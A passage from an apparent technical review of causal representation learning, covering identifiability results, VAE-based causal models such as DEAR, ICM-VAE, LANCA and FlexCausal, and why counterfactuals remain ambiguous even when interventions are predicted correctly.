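Suppose $z = (1, 2.5, 6.5)$ with noise $e = (1, 0.5, -1)$, and an intervention sets $z_2$ to 0. The result is $z = (1, 0, -1)$, in which $z_3$ has also changed because it depends on $z_2$. Under the original equations, the noise that would produce this second state is $(1, -2, -1)$, which differs from the original noise only in the second coordinate. A code that mixed $e_1$ and $e_2$ by a rotation would show two changes, so it would not fit data in which every intervention has a single target.

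The theorem also needs perfect interventions, in which the new value is independent of everything that came before. This excludes mixtures such as $z_1 + z_2$, which would still depend on the old $z_1$ after an intervention on $z_2$. The factors must be real-valued, each factor must be the target in some pairs, and each causal equation must be smoothly invertible in its noise term. If two models meet these conditions and give the same distribution of image pairs, their factors and graphs agree up to the order of the factors and a smooth invertible transformation of each one.

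Brehmer and colleagues first built a VAE with an explicit graph, but training often stopped at local minima with the wrong graph. Their second design, the implicit latent causal model (ILCM), encodes images as noise terms and learns the function that turns noise into causal factors. The graph is implicit in that function, and a separate algorithm extracts it after training.

The baseline for ILCM was a VAE that also trained on pairs but assumed independent factors. The table gives each model's disentanglement score, which is 1 when each latent factor carries information about a single true factor, followed by the average number of wrong arrows in its graph. Both models used the same graph-finding method.

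| Dataset | ILCM | VAE with independent factors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-variable toy data | 0.99; 0 | 0.35; 1.00 |
| Rendered objects under a spotlight | 0.99; 0 | 0.82; 1.67 |
| Robot arm and connected lights | 0.97; 0 | 0.34; 5.00 |

Both models identified the intervention's target at least 96% of the time, so knowing which intervention took place was not enough to recover the factors. ILCM worked with up to about ten variables but had difficulty when the lights had discrete states instead of continuous brightness. Brehmer and colleagues call the setting "far from practical", partly because the rest of the noise is unlikely to stay fixed in real recordings.

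### Time series with known targets

*CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) uses image sequences instead of matched pairs, with a record of which factors someone intervened on at each step. The values of the interventions can remain unknown. CITRIS is a VAE that sorts its latent coordinates into one block per causal factor, plus a block for everything else. It predicts each factor's block from the previous latent state and that factor's intervention record.

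If a block mixed a ball's horizontal and vertical positions, an intervention on either would change how the block behaves. A prediction that uses only one of the two intervention records would then fit badly, so training favors putting the positions in separate blocks. This can't work if the data contain no interventions on either position, or only interventions on both at once. Lippe and colleagues proved that in some such systems the factors can't be uniquely determined from the data.

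Even with separate interventions, CITRIS recovers only the part of a factor that the interventions affect, so the learned factors depend on which interventions are available. Lippe and colleagues give the example of a ball that moves freely within one of two boxes. An intervention moves it to the other box but keeps its relative position there. The ball's block then represents which box it is in, and the block for everything else represents its position inside the box.

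CITRIS also assumes that every cause takes one time step to act. The pendulum pictures would violate this, because the shadow moves in the same frame as the light. According to *Causal Machine Learning*, CITRIS does not recover the true graph when effects are instantaneous. A successor, iCITRIS, allows instantaneous effects but requires perfect interventions, whereas CITRIS also accepts soft ones.

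In tests on rendered videos of a teapot, CITRIS's blocks predicted their own factors with an average $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The average for the wrong factor each block predicted best was 0.02. A version of iVAE with access to the same intervention records averaged 0.78 for the right factors and 0.21 for the wrong ones.

### Separate experiments

Many experiments provide neither pairs nor sequences. Single-cell RNA sequencing, for example, often destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell both with and without an intervention (Zhang, Squires and colleagues, 2023, *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*). The data are then one collection of untreated cells and other collections of treated cells.

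*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) shows how interventional data can identify factors when the decoder is a polynomial. It first proves that perfect reconstruction with a polynomial decoder of the same degree leaves only affine mixing, in which each learned factor is a weighted sum of the true factors plus a constant. For example, with a single factor and quadratic decoders, both the learned factor $\hat z$ and its square must be polynomials of degree at most two in the true factor $z$. If $\hat z$ had degree two, its square would have degree four, so $\hat z$ must be linear in $z$.

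The second step uses a hard intervention. Suppose one dataset comes from the chain under $do(z_2 = 5)$, and we require one learned coordinate to be constant across it. A mixture such as $z_2 + 0.5z_1$ fails because $z_1$ still varies. Only $z_2$ meets this requirement, up to scale and shift. The learner doesn't have to know which factor the experimenter fixed, or at what value, and the proof makes no assumption about the graph. But identifying every factor requires a hard intervention on each one.

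The guarantee weakens as the conditions become more realistic. Ahuja and colleagues recover only blocks of factors from perfect interventions that leave the target random, and from some imperfect ones. If the decoder is smooth but not polynomial, the recovery is approximate and requires interventions that set each factor to many different fixed values.

Zhang and colleagues studied soft interventions with unknown targets, again with a polynomial decoder and at least one intervention per factor. In their two-variable example, two different sets of factors explain the same data. The original factors satisfy $z_2 = z_1 + e_2$, and one experiment raises $z_1$ by 1 while another raises $z_2$ by 1. The same data can be described with the variables $a = z_2$ and $b = z_2 - z_1$. The first experiment then raises $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged, while the second raises $b$ by 1, and $a$ rises with it.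 Since $a = b + z_1$, with $z_1$ now acting as noise, $b \to a$ fits the data as well as $z_1 \to z_2$ does.

Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming linear interventional faithfulness. Roughly, this means that an intervention's effect on a direct child of its target must not disappear when one adds to the child multiples of the target or of variables the target does not influence. Our chain violates this assumption, because $z_2 - 2z_1 = e_2$ and no intervention on $z_1$ can change $e_2$. The same subtraction works in any linear model where the target has a child, so the guarantee does not cover the linear equations of CausalVAE's causal layer. Where the guarantee applies, one can recover the latent causal model up to an equivalence class and predict the effects of unseen combinations of interventions. Zhang and colleagues built a VAE based on this result and used it to predict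 the effects of combined genetic perturbations.

### The guarantees side by side

| Data needed | Main assumptions | What the theorem recovers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images with side information $u$ (iVAE) | Factors independent given $u$, with distributions that vary enough | Factors, up to order and a separate transformation of each |
| A label for every factor (CausalVAE) | Factors independent given the labels, with one coordinate per label | Factors, up to scale and shift; graph, up to a "linear equivalent class" |
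| Image pairs, unknown targets (ILCM) | Perfect interventions on every factor, one at a time; all other noise unchanged | Factors and graph, up to order and a smooth transformation of each factor |
| Time series, known targets (CITRIS) | No effects within a time step; no target record that fixes another | The part of each factor that interventions change, as a block |
| Separate datasets, hard interventions | Polynomial decoder; the other factors still vary freely | Each intervened factor, up to order, scale and shift |
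| Separate datasets, other perfect and some imperfect interventions | Polynomial decoder; the target's range no longer depends on its ancestors | Blocks of factors, up to affine mixing |
| Separate datasets, soft interventions, unknown targets | Polynomial decoder; every factor targeted; linear interventional faithfulness | Latent causal model, up to an equivalence class |

All these theorems also assume that the noiseless image determines the factors. That assumption fails if one object hides another, or if the shadow falls outside the picture.

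### From a theorem to a trained model

The theorems apply only to a model that fits the true distribution perfectly. For iVAE, Khemakhem and colleagues proved that training finds the right answer if it has infinite data, uses an encoder flexible enough to represent the true posterior, and reaches a global maximum of the ELBO. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, and the theorems give no bound on the resulting error in the factors.

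The approximation is sometimes good. On synthetic data with five factors and 40 classes of 1,000 samples each, iVAE's factors had a mean correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. For CITRIS, Lippe and colleagues added a small network that predicts the intervention targets from the latent factors. Without it, the $R^2$ on the teapot videos fell from 0.96 to 0.79, although the CITRIS theorem applies equally with or without the network.

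*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) reports that CITRIS did not recover the known factors of a simple physical system. It also failed when synthetic images and measurements replaced the real ones, so imperfections in the real recordings can't fully explain the failure. The study could not determine the cause.

In 2026, Li and colleagues combined causal constraints with reconstruction, contrastive learning and the prediction of hidden parts of the input. They found that the value of a constraint depended strongly on the training objective used with it, which an identifiability proof for the constraint alone would not show.

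Even after perfect recovery, a user needs measured examples to set a factor to a chosen value. Suppose a factor represents distance and the user wants to set it to 3 metres. If the theorem guarantees recovery up to scale and shift, two images with known distances are enough. If images at 1 and 5 metres have codes of $-0.4$ and 1.2, the code for 3 metres is 0.4. ILCM's theorem allows any smooth invertible transformation, so the code for 3 metres could lie anywhere between $-0.4$ and 1.2, and the user would need many more measured examples. The user also has to find out which coordinate represents distance, since the order of the coordinates is arbitrary.

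The same freedom changes the equations. Measuring $z_2$ in a unit twice as large halves its values and changes the chain's two arrow weights from 2 and 3 to 1 and 6, so the size of a learned weight means little without the units. A nonlinear transformation can turn a linear equation into one that a linear causal layer can't represent.

### What does a causal layer add to labels?

If every factor has a label, the user already knows which coordinate is which and what its units are. The causal layer adds little to identifying the factors. Yang and colleagues treat the mask layer as part of the decoder in their proof, reasoning that it does not affect the quality of the factors. Consistent with this, a model with labels but no causal layer aligned with the concepts about as well as CausalVAE did in their experiments.

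The layer lets the model pass a change from a cause to its effects. But a user with a complete table of labels could fit those equations directly to the table and train a separate decoder to generate images from the labels. The advantage of doing both in one network is therefore hard to see from the theorem or the alignment scores.

However, labels do not always separate causally linked factors. In *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained a classifier on synthetic points with two binary properties, $A$ and $B$. In ordinary data, $B$ always copied $A$. In 400 of the 40,000 training samples, an intervention set $B$ at random. Every sample had both labels, and a perfect classifier was possible.

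The network predicted $A$ correctly for 99.97% of ordinary test samples but only 58.56% of those with an intervention on $B$. Always guessing the more common value of $A$ would have been correct about 60% of the time. The network had learned to predict $A$ from $B$, whose boundary was simpler. Unlike a VAE, this classifier did not have to reconstruct its input, and training on the labels alone did little to make it represent the two properties separately.

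Giving the interventional samples as much weight as the ordinary ones raised accuracy under intervention to 68.65% but lowered accuracy on ordinary samples to 93.24%. Sreekumar and Boddeti's own method, RepLIn, instead uses the known graph in the training loss. It penalizes any statistical dependence between the representations of $A$ and $B$ in the samples where the intervention has made $A$ and $B$ independent.

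## How do later designs go beyond a linear causal layer?

Later designs replace CausalVAE's linear equations with more flexible ones, usually neural networks, but most need more information about the causal graph. LANCA is the exception among the five below. It learns the graph without labels, but its theorem assumes the graph is already correct.

A linear equation can miss a cause entirely. Suppose $z_1$ is standard normal and $z_2 = z_1^2 + e_2$. High and low values of $z_1$ both raise $z_2$, so the covariance is zero and the best linear fit gives the arrow from $z_1$ to $z_2$ a weight of zero. After $do(z_1 = 3)$, the mean of $z_2$ should be 9, but a layer with that weight would leave it at 1. CausalVAE's nonlinear functions $g_i$ can't correct this while the weight stays at zero, because their input from $z_1$ is multiplied by that weight.

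### DEAR: a causal model as the prior

DEAR, the model proposed in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*, keeps a linear system but transforms each variable before and after it:

$$z = f\left((I - A^T)^{-1} h(e)\right)$$

The functions $f$ and $h$ act on each coordinate separately. If $f$ is the exponential function, the logarithms of the factors follow linear equations, so causes multiply instead of adding up. But an intervention requires an invertible $f$, and a continuous invertible function of one variable either always rises or always falls. An effect in DEAR therefore can't fall and then rise as its cause increases, which rules out the squared equation above. The length of a rod's shadow can fall and then rise as the rod turns, because the shadow is shortest when the rod points at the light.

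DEAR's encoder outputs the factors directly, whereas CausalVAE's outputs the noise terms, and DEAR uses the SCM as the prior. During training, a discriminator network learns to distinguish real images paired with their encoded factors from generated images paired with the SCM-sampled factors that produced them. The other networks learn to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable. DEAR needs this adversarial training because the KL divergence has no closed form for its prior and generator.

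A separate loss aligns the encoder with the labels, and it can use a much smaller sample than the rest of the training. The paper proves that this loss conflicts with an independent prior when the true factors are causally related. As with β-VAE, an entangled code can match such a prior perfectly, so it has a lower total loss than a disentangled code, which fits the prior badly, unless the weight on the label loss exceeds a threshold that nobody can estimate in practice. The conflict disappears when the model uses a causal prior flexible enough to contain the true distribution.

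The user gives DEAR at least a causal order of the factors, and DEAR learns the weights during training. To compute $do(z_i = c)$, it encodes the image, sets $z_i$ to $c$ and recomputes the other factors in causal order. The user can keep the image's noise, which gives a counterfactual, or draw new noise.

Given only the order, DEAR found the right graph for Pendulum. On CelebA it learned a false arrow from youth to gender, possibly because of how the photographs were selected. The main numerical test measured how accurately a classifier trained on the learned codes detected a fixed combination of six face attributes. With 100 training images, DEAR reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for the best labelled VAE with an independent prior. A version of DEAR with a linear $f$ reached 83.5%, so little of the gain came from the nonlinear equations. The test involved no interventions, which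 the paper illustrates with pictures instead.

### Flows as causal equations

A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns a simple distribution into a more complicated one while keeping its density computable. Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms*, used a flow for the causal equations of their model, ICM-VAE:

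$$z_i = \exp(a_i)\, e_i + b_i$$

Two neural networks compute $a_i$ and $b_i$ from the parents of $z_i$, so the parents can both shift the factor and stretch its noise. Suppose that $b_2 = 2z_1$ and that the noise is multiplied by 1 when $z_1 = 1$ and by 2 when $z_1 = 2$. The observed case $(1, 2.5)$ has noise 0.5, as in the earlier chain, but $z_2$ under $do(z_1 = 2)$ is $4 + 2 \times 0.5 = 5$ instead of 4.5.

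ICM-VAE needs the causal graph and a label for every factor. Its prior for each factor depends on both the label and the factor's parents, whereas CausalVAE's label prior treats the factors as independent. A theorem shows that the factors and their equations can be recovered up to reordering and a separate transformation of each factor. It assumes that the factors have no hidden common causes, that the image determines them, and that the labels vary enough. An intervention sets one factor and propagates the change to its descendants.

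For the main comparison, Komanduri and colleagues used a disentanglement score that equals 1 when each latent coordinate helps predict only one true factor. ICM-VAE scored 0.997 on Pendulum and 0.988 on Flow, against 0.885 and 0.819 for CausalVAE. SCM-VAE, which has nonlinear equations with additive noise, scored lower than CausalVAE on Pendulum (0.764) but higher on Flow (0.854), so nonlinear equations alone don't reliably improve the score.

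*Causal Flow-based Variational Auto-Encoder for Disentangled Causal Representation Learning* (Fan, Kou and Gao, 2023) places a flow of the same form between the encoder and the decoder. The model needs labels and either the true graph or a larger graph that contains it. To intervene on a factor, the method sets it at both the input and the output of the flow and recomputes the other factors in order. This treats the flow's inputs as the noise terms of an SCM, which should be independent of one another. However, the KL term applies to the flow's outputs, so nothing in the training objective directly makes the inputs independent.

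On the face task from the DEAR paper, with the smaller sample of 100, this model scored 81.0% and a plain VAE with the same labels scored 60.3%. On Pendulum they scored 99.0% and 98.3%. The large gap on faces is hard to interpret because DEAR scored only 61.0% in this comparison, 23 points below the result in its own paper. Also, with the larger sample, DEAR, the plain VAE and β-VAE all scored about 68.5% with almost no variation between runs, which suggests that their classifiers just predicted the more common class.

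### LANCA: noise as a residual

Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, tried to replace the labels with an assumption about the noise. Their model, LANCA, encodes an image as factors, predicts each factor from its parents with a neural network, and treats whatever is left over as noise:

$$\hat e_i = z_i - f_i(\text{parents of } z_i)$$

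If the assumption is right, these residuals should be independent of one another. LANCA compares the residuals of a batch of images with independent normal draws, and training reduces the difference.

This requires precise values of $z$, so LANCA's encoder returns a single code for each image instead of a distribution, which makes it a Wasserstein autoencoder and not a VAE. If a random encoder added independent noise with standard deviation 0.5 to $z_1$ and $z_2$ in the three-variable chain, the residual $z_2 - 2z_1$ would have variance $1 + 0.25 + 4 \times 0.25 = 2.25$ instead of 1. It would also have a covariance of $-0.5$ with the sampled $z_1$, so even the true equation would fail the test for independence.

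LANCA learns an order for the factors and allows arrows only from earlier factors to later ones, so the graph cannot contain loops and CausalVAE's acyclicity penalty is unnecessary. A sparsity term removes unneeded arrows, but it starts only after a warm-up period because it could otherwise remove all of them before the model has learned any equations. To compute interventions, LANCA performs all three steps of abduction, action and prediction, using the residuals as the noise.

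The identifiability theorem assumes that a learned factor is already a smooth, invertible function of one true factor. If the true and learned factors both have additive noise that is independent of their parents, that function can only rescale and shift the true factor. For example, suppose $s_2 = s_1 + n_2$ but the model learned $\exp(s_2)$. The learned factor equals $\exp(s_1)\exp(n_2)$, so the same noise has a larger effect when $s_1$ is high, and no additive equation with independent noise can reproduce that.

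The conditions are demanding:

- Each learned factor corresponds to a single true factor.
- The learned graph is correct.
- The true equation is differentiable, and the factor responds to its parents almost everywhere.
- The factor has at least one parent.

On Pendulum, the last condition limits the theorem to the shadow's length and position, which excludes the pendulum's angle and the light's position. The theorem therefore fixes the scale of some factors once the model has found them, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will find them.

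Ong and colleagues also proved that the encoder might not recover the true causal variables. If $s_2 = h(s_1) + n_2$, a flexible encoder can output the noise terms, $z_1 = s_1$ and $z_2 = s_2 - h(s_1) = n_2$, which meet the noise requirement with no arrow between them. LANCA's sparsity term would favour this solution because it has fewer arrows. They argue that training tends not to reach this solution in practice.

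Their results on the graph are inconclusive. The table shows the average number of graph errors over ten runs, followed by the average mutual information between each true factor and its matched latent factor (higher is better).

| Model | Pendulum | Flow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LANCA | 4.0; 1.00 | 4.3; 1.12 |
| CausalVAE without labels | 5.3; 1.01 | 4.9; 0.38 |
| CausalVAE with labels | 7.4; 2.01 | 5.8; 2.22 |

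LANCA has the fewest graph errors, but it makes four on Pendulum, the same number as a model that drew no arrows, because the true graph has four. The Flow graph, as Komanduri and colleagues describe it, has three arrows, so a model that drew none would make fewer errors than any model in the table. LANCA captured much more information about the factors on Flow than the unlabelled CausalVAE, but labels still roughly doubled the information on both datasets.

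The setup also favoured LANCA's assumption because Ong and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the effects in both datasets. Training used no labels, but they chose the training settings using metrics that require the true factors.

A third dataset, CANDLE, shows rendered objects against photographic backgrounds. LANCA separated the objects' properties into different coordinates better than the other models did. But it scored 0.061, about the same as β-VAE's 0.062, on a measure of whether changing a latent factor produces only the expected change in the image.

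### FlexCausal: vector factors and small steps

FlexCausal, which Jin and colleagues introduced in January 2026, again needs a fixed graph and a label for every factor. It uses nonlinear equations with additive noise. Like CausalVAE, it represents each factor as a vector. CausalVAE's encoder treats the uncertainty in each number as independent, while FlexCausal's encoder can represent correlations within a vector, but not between vectors.

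The noise can have almost any distribution, because a separate flow learns the density for each factor. To test this, Jin and colleagues built Filter, a dataset of 12,000 rendered images of a translucent triangle and its shadow. The triangle hangs near one of two heights and has one of three colours. A standard normal prior fits such clusters poorly, because it puts most of its probability near the middle.

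Interventions are different too. Setting a whole vector to arbitrary constants could produce a code unlike that of any real image, and the decoder might then generate nonsense. FlexCausal instead moves the factor along a learned direction:

$$do(z_k = z_k + \tau v_k)$$

The direction $v_k$ runs from the average code of images with low labels for that factor to the average code of images with high labels. The user chooses the step size $\tau$, and the causal equations update the descendants.

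This is a soft intervention, because the new value still depends on the factor's parents. For a single observed case, raising $z_2$ from 2.5 to 3.5 has the same effects as setting it to 3.5. Across a population, the two interventions differ. Adding 1 to $z_2$ in the chain leaves its variance at 5, whereas $do(z_2 = 3.5)$ reduces it to zero.

During training, FlexCausal also decodes altered factors into an image, encodes that image again and penalizes any mismatch between the original and re-encoded factors. This encourages the decoder to produce images that match what the causal equations predict. This penalty can't detect a wrong equation, however, because the same equations supply the target.

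FlexCausal scored higher than CausalVAE on Filter (98.9 to 95.6) and Pendulum (98.9 to 91.1) when measured by MIC, the measure of dependence between factors and labels used for CausalVAE. The differences on faces were small. FlexCausal led by 60.3 to 57.7 on the smile group and trailed by 41.6 to 41.8 on the age group. Removing the flow prior lowered FlexCausal's score on Filter to 91.9, below that of the linear CausalVAE, while removing correlations inside the blocks lowered it only to 98.2. The model of the noise therefore seems to matter more here than the nonlinear equations. As with the earlier models, these scores don't measure the accuracy of interventions.

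### Why flexibility makes the structure harder to recover

Assuming that noise is additive can reveal the direction of an arrow because it excludes many alternatives. In the earlier example $z_2 = z_1^2 + e_2$, when $z_2$ is large, the likely values of $z_1$ form two clusters, one positive and one negative, which move apart as $z_2$ grows. No equation of the form $z_1 = f(z_2) + e_1$ with independent noise can produce this pattern, so the data fit only one direction.

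If noise can enter the equation in any way, the reverse direction always fits. One can draw $z_2$ first and then use an equation that turns random noise into a draw from the distribution of $z_1$ given $z_2$, which produces exactly the same joint distribution. The more flexible models therefore usually take the graph, or at least the order of the variables, from the user. Komanduri and colleagues note that most methods for learning a graph need restrictions such as additive noise.

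But simpler equations don't always make it easier to find the graph. An assumption about the equations helps only if it excludes the wrong graph, and linear equations with Gaussian noise can fit equally well in both directions, as the reversed chain showed.

The noise can remain ambiguous even when the graph is known. Suppose we change the chain's second equation to $z_2 = 2z_1 - e_2$ whenever $z_1$ is above 1.5. The distribution of $z_2$ for each value of $z_1$ stays the same because $e_2$ is symmetric around zero, but for the observed case $(1, 2.5)$, the answer under $do(z_1 = 2)$ changes from 4.5 to 3.5. An unrestricted neural network would allow this change of sign. Additive noise excludes it, and so does ICM-VAE's equation, because $\exp(a_i)$ is always positive.

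A flexible encoder adds another ambiguity because it can remove a causal effect before the factors reach the causal layer, as LANCA's counterexample shows. Labels prevent this by tying each factor to a measured quantity. Designs with labels can therefore use more flexible equations, if the labels are accurate and the supplied graph is correct. LANCA needs neither labels nor a supplied graph, but it is not guaranteed to separate the factors.

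| Design | Causal equations | Graph | Labels | Computing do() | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DEAR | Linear after a separate transformation of each factor | User supplies at least the order | Yes, but a small sample can suffice | Set the factor, recompute the others in order | 84.4% on the face task; best labelled VAE with an independent prior, 77.1% |
| ICM-VAE | Parents shift and stretch the noise | User supplies it | Every factor | Set the factor, update its descendants | Disentanglement of 0.997 on Pendulum; CausalVAE, 0.885 |
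| Causal-flow VAE | Same form as ICM-VAE, placed after the encoder | User supplies it or a larger graph | Every factor of interest | Set the flow's input and output, recompute the others | 81.0% on the face task; plain VAE, 60.3% |
| LANCA | Neural network plus additive noise | Model learns it | None in training, but used to choose settings | Find the residuals, set the factor, recompute the others | 4.0 graph errors on Pendulum; an empty graph also has 4 |
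| FlexCausal | Neural network plus additive noise with a learned distribution | User supplies it | Every factor | Shift the factor along a learned direction, update its descendants | MIC of 98.9 on Filter; CausalVAE, 95.6 |

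## Why can a model predict interventions correctly and still get counterfactuals wrong?

Experiments show how outcomes are distributed under each action, but not which outcomes under different actions belong to the same individual. Answering a counterfactual query requires that pairing. Two models can therefore predict the same outcome distribution for every intervention and still give different counterfactual answers for an individual, even when the causal graph is known and data are unlimited.

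### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Suppose $x$ is 0 or 1, and $e$ is independent noise with a standard normal distribution (any distribution symmetric about 0 would work). Two models compute $y$ from them:

$$\text{Model A: } y = x + e \qquad\qquad \text{Model B: } y = x + (1 - 2x)e$$

When $x = 0$, both models give $y = e$. When $x = 1$, model A gives $y = 1 + e$ and model B gives $y = 1 - e$. These two expressions have the same distribution because $e$ is symmetric, so the models predict the same distribution of $y$ under $do(x = 0)$ and under $do(x = 1)$.

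In a case with $x = 0$ and $y = 0.5$, abduction gives $e = 0.5$ in both models, with no uncertainty. But if $x$ had been 1, $y$ would have been 1.5 according to model A and 0.5 according to model B.

If $x$ is a treatment and $y$ is a health score, the average benefit is 1 in both models. In model A, everyone gains exactly 1. In model B, the gain is $1 - 2e$, so the treatment harms everyone with $e$ above 0.5, about 31% of people. A randomized trial of any size would give the same results under both models.

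Choosing the wrong model can be worse than ignoring the observed outcome. If model B is true and we use model A, the error is $2e$, so the mean squared error is 4. Always answering with the interventional mean, 1, gives an error of $e$ and a mean squared error of 1. Models between A and B are also possible. If the noise is normal, its values under $x = 1$ and $x = 0$ can have any correlation, so any expected answer between 0.5 and 1.5 fits the data.

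### Relabelling the noise

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) calls this ambiguity a gauge freedom, the physics term for a change of description that leaves every observable prediction the same. One can relabel the noise separately for each action, as long as its distribution doesn't change. Model B is model A with $e$ relabelled as $-e$ when $x = 1$.

Using $-e$ for both actions would be harmless. The equation would be $y = x - e$, abduction would give $e = -0.5$, and the answer would still be 1.5. So a model doesn't have to recover the true noise, but each of its noise values must correspond to the same true noise value under every action. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023) proved this in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* for bijective mechanisms, in which noise values and outcomes correspond one to one for each setting of the parents. Two such mechanisms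 give the same counterfactuals exactly when an invertible function, the same for every setting of the parents, converts the noise of one into the noise of the other.

More noise terms allow more relabellings. Suppose a random push moves a ball by $(e_1, e_2)$ from a starting point that depends on $x$. A rival model could rotate the push by 90 degrees whenever $x = 1$. In that model, a push that moved the ball 0.5 to the right under $x = 0$ would have moved it 0.5 upwards under $x = 1$. As with the rotated latent codes earlier, the rotation leaves the distribution unchanged, so both models fit the data equally well. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) uses this argument to prove that data alone cannot identify counterfactuals for general mechanisms with several noise terms. The result applies to VAEs, and more data or a larger network doesn't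 help.

They also proposed measuring the ambiguity by training a second model to fit the data as well as the first, but with counterfactuals that differ from the first model's as much as possible. They tried this on a simulated relationship between the thickness and brightness of handwritten digits, which has one noise term. The second model's fit worsened as soon as they pushed its counterfactuals away from the first model's. In an example with two noise terms, the fit stayed good until the mean squared difference between the models' counterfactuals was about as large as the mean squared change caused by the intervention. A small difference is only moderately reassuring, because training may fail to find the well-fitting model whose counterfactuals differ most.

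### What makes the answer unique

*Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) divides earlier results into those that restrict the causal structure and those that restrict the mechanisms. The best-known restriction on mechanisms is monotonicity. According to a theorem in the work of Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, the counterfactual is unique under two conditions:

- The noise is independent of the parents.
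- The outcome is a strictly increasing function of a single noise term for every value of the parents, or strictly decreasing for every value.

Each case then keeps its rank when $x$ changes. An outcome of 0.5 is at the 69th percentile under $x = 0$, and the 69th percentile under $x = 1$ is 1.5, so the counterfactual outcome is 1.5, as in model A. Model B is bijective but violates monotonicity, because $y$ rises with $e$ when $x = 0$ and falls with $e$ when $x = 1$.

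Additive noise and ICM-VAE's equation are both special cases of this rule, so these designs give a unique answer to each counterfactual query if the factors and graph are right. But the answer is unique only because of the assumed form of the equation, and the data can't confirm that form, since model B fits just as well.

Measuring an additional variable, such as which group each case belongs to, can also help. Suppose $e$ averages 0.3 in one group and $-0.3$ in another, and $x$ is random within each group. The mean of $y$ when $x = 1$ in the first group is then 1.3 in model A and 0.7 in model B, so the data can distinguish the two models. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues proved a version of this result that covers several noise terms and doesn't need monotonicity. Their version requires that the noise be independent of the parents within each group and that its distribution vary enough between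 groups.

One experiment used ellipses, with the pair of axis lengths as the noise. Given one point at a known angle, the model had to draw the rest of the ellipse. A model trained with the grouping variable had an average error of 1%. Another was trained without it, on angles shuffled to be independent of the noise, and its average error was 607%. Randomizing the cause, here the angle, removes confounding, but it doesn't determine which noise values at one angle correspond to those at another.

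Monotonicity is most plausible for single measured attributes of an image. Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, discuss brain scans with attributes such as age and brain volume. It seems roughly reasonable that someone with a large brain for their age would still have a large brain for their age if they were older or younger. The rest of the scan depends on the folding of the cortex, the scanner and the depth of the slice. This noise has thousands of dimensions and no natural order, so a scan has no rank that could stay the same when age changes.

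Vishnubhatla and colleagues describe optimal transport as the high-dimensional counterpart of monotonicity. Among all maps from noise to images that produce the right distribution, an optimal-transport map moves the noise the least, usually measured by mean squared distance. When $x = 1$, model A moves $e$ to $1 + e$, a mean squared distance of 1. Model B moves it to $1 - e$, a mean squared distance of 5, so optimal transport selects model A. A designer has to impose this condition while training the image generator and can't add it afterward. The condition is also an assumption about how real images arise, and the true map may not be the one that moves the noise the least.

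### Reusing what the outcome revealed

*Counterfactual World Models* instead takes its extra information from physics. It studies joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), world models that predict the code of the next image instead of its pixels. Suppose a boat chose action $a$ while a hidden current pushed it, and the next state had the code $z_{t+1}$. The prediction for a different action $a'$ is

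$$\mu(z_t, a') + r, \qquad \text{with } r = z_{t+1} - \mu(z_t, a)$$

where $\mu$ is the ordinary world model's average prediction. The residual $r$ contains the effect of the current, and the formula applies it unchanged to the new action. In the two-model example, $r = 0.5 - 0$, so the answer is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, as in model A.

The method assumes that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. Over a short step of duration $h$, each force changes the state by an amount proportional to $h$. Each can alter the other's effect only through the movement it has already caused, so their interaction is proportional to $h^2$. If the disturbance has a clear effect on the outcome, the unexplained share of the variance it causes is also proportional to $h^2$, so halving a sufficiently short step cuts that share to about a quarter.

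The interaction ratio measures how badly the assumption fails:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(y(a') - y(a))}{\text{Var}(y(a'))}$$

Here $y(a)$ and $y(a')$ are the outcomes of the two actions under the same noise. The ratio is 0 in model A and 4 in model B. When the ratio is above 1, reusing the residual gives a worse counterfactual prediction than ignoring the observed outcome.

The experiments used simulators, which can replay an event with the same disturbance and a different action. Scores are $R^2$ values for physical quantities such as positions and joint angles. On four simulators, including a robot hand and a ball-in-cup game, the ordinary predictor scored 38–46%, and reusing the residual raised the score to 86–96% without retraining. A reference predictor given the simulator and its full state, but not the disturbance, scored 49–51%. When the experimenters swapped outcomes between events,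 the corrected score fell to between −15% and 6%, so the improvement came from information about the particular event. For an underwater vehicle, reaching 90–94% required 16 times as much data.

For these scores, an additional network trained on labelled states converted the codes to physical quantities before the correction. Correcting the codes directly gave 73–94% on the first four simulators.

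The method failed where the theory predicts it would. If a faulty motor delivers a random fraction of each command, $y = a(1 + e)$, the noise has a larger effect on larger commands. With this kind of fault on the robot hand, the corrected $R^2$ was about −12%, which is worse than always guessing the average, compared with 41–42% for the ordinary predictor. The method also failed when a disturbance could determine whether a pusher touched a block. It scored between −44% and 6% on the block's velocities, even with exact averages from the simulator, while predictions that ignored the outcome scored 20–39%.

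We can sometimes spot the problem in ordinary data, because outcomes spread more widely under larger commands when a motor is faulty in this way. But equal spreads don't guarantee correct counterfactuals, since models A and B have the same spread under both values of $x$.

### What a VAE recovers about a case

A VAE adds a second source of error, because it infers the noise only approximately. The model in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) generates an image from its attributes and two kinds of noise. The encoder infers the first, a latent code $z$, as a distribution. The second is a pixel residual, the part of the image missing from the decoder's average output.

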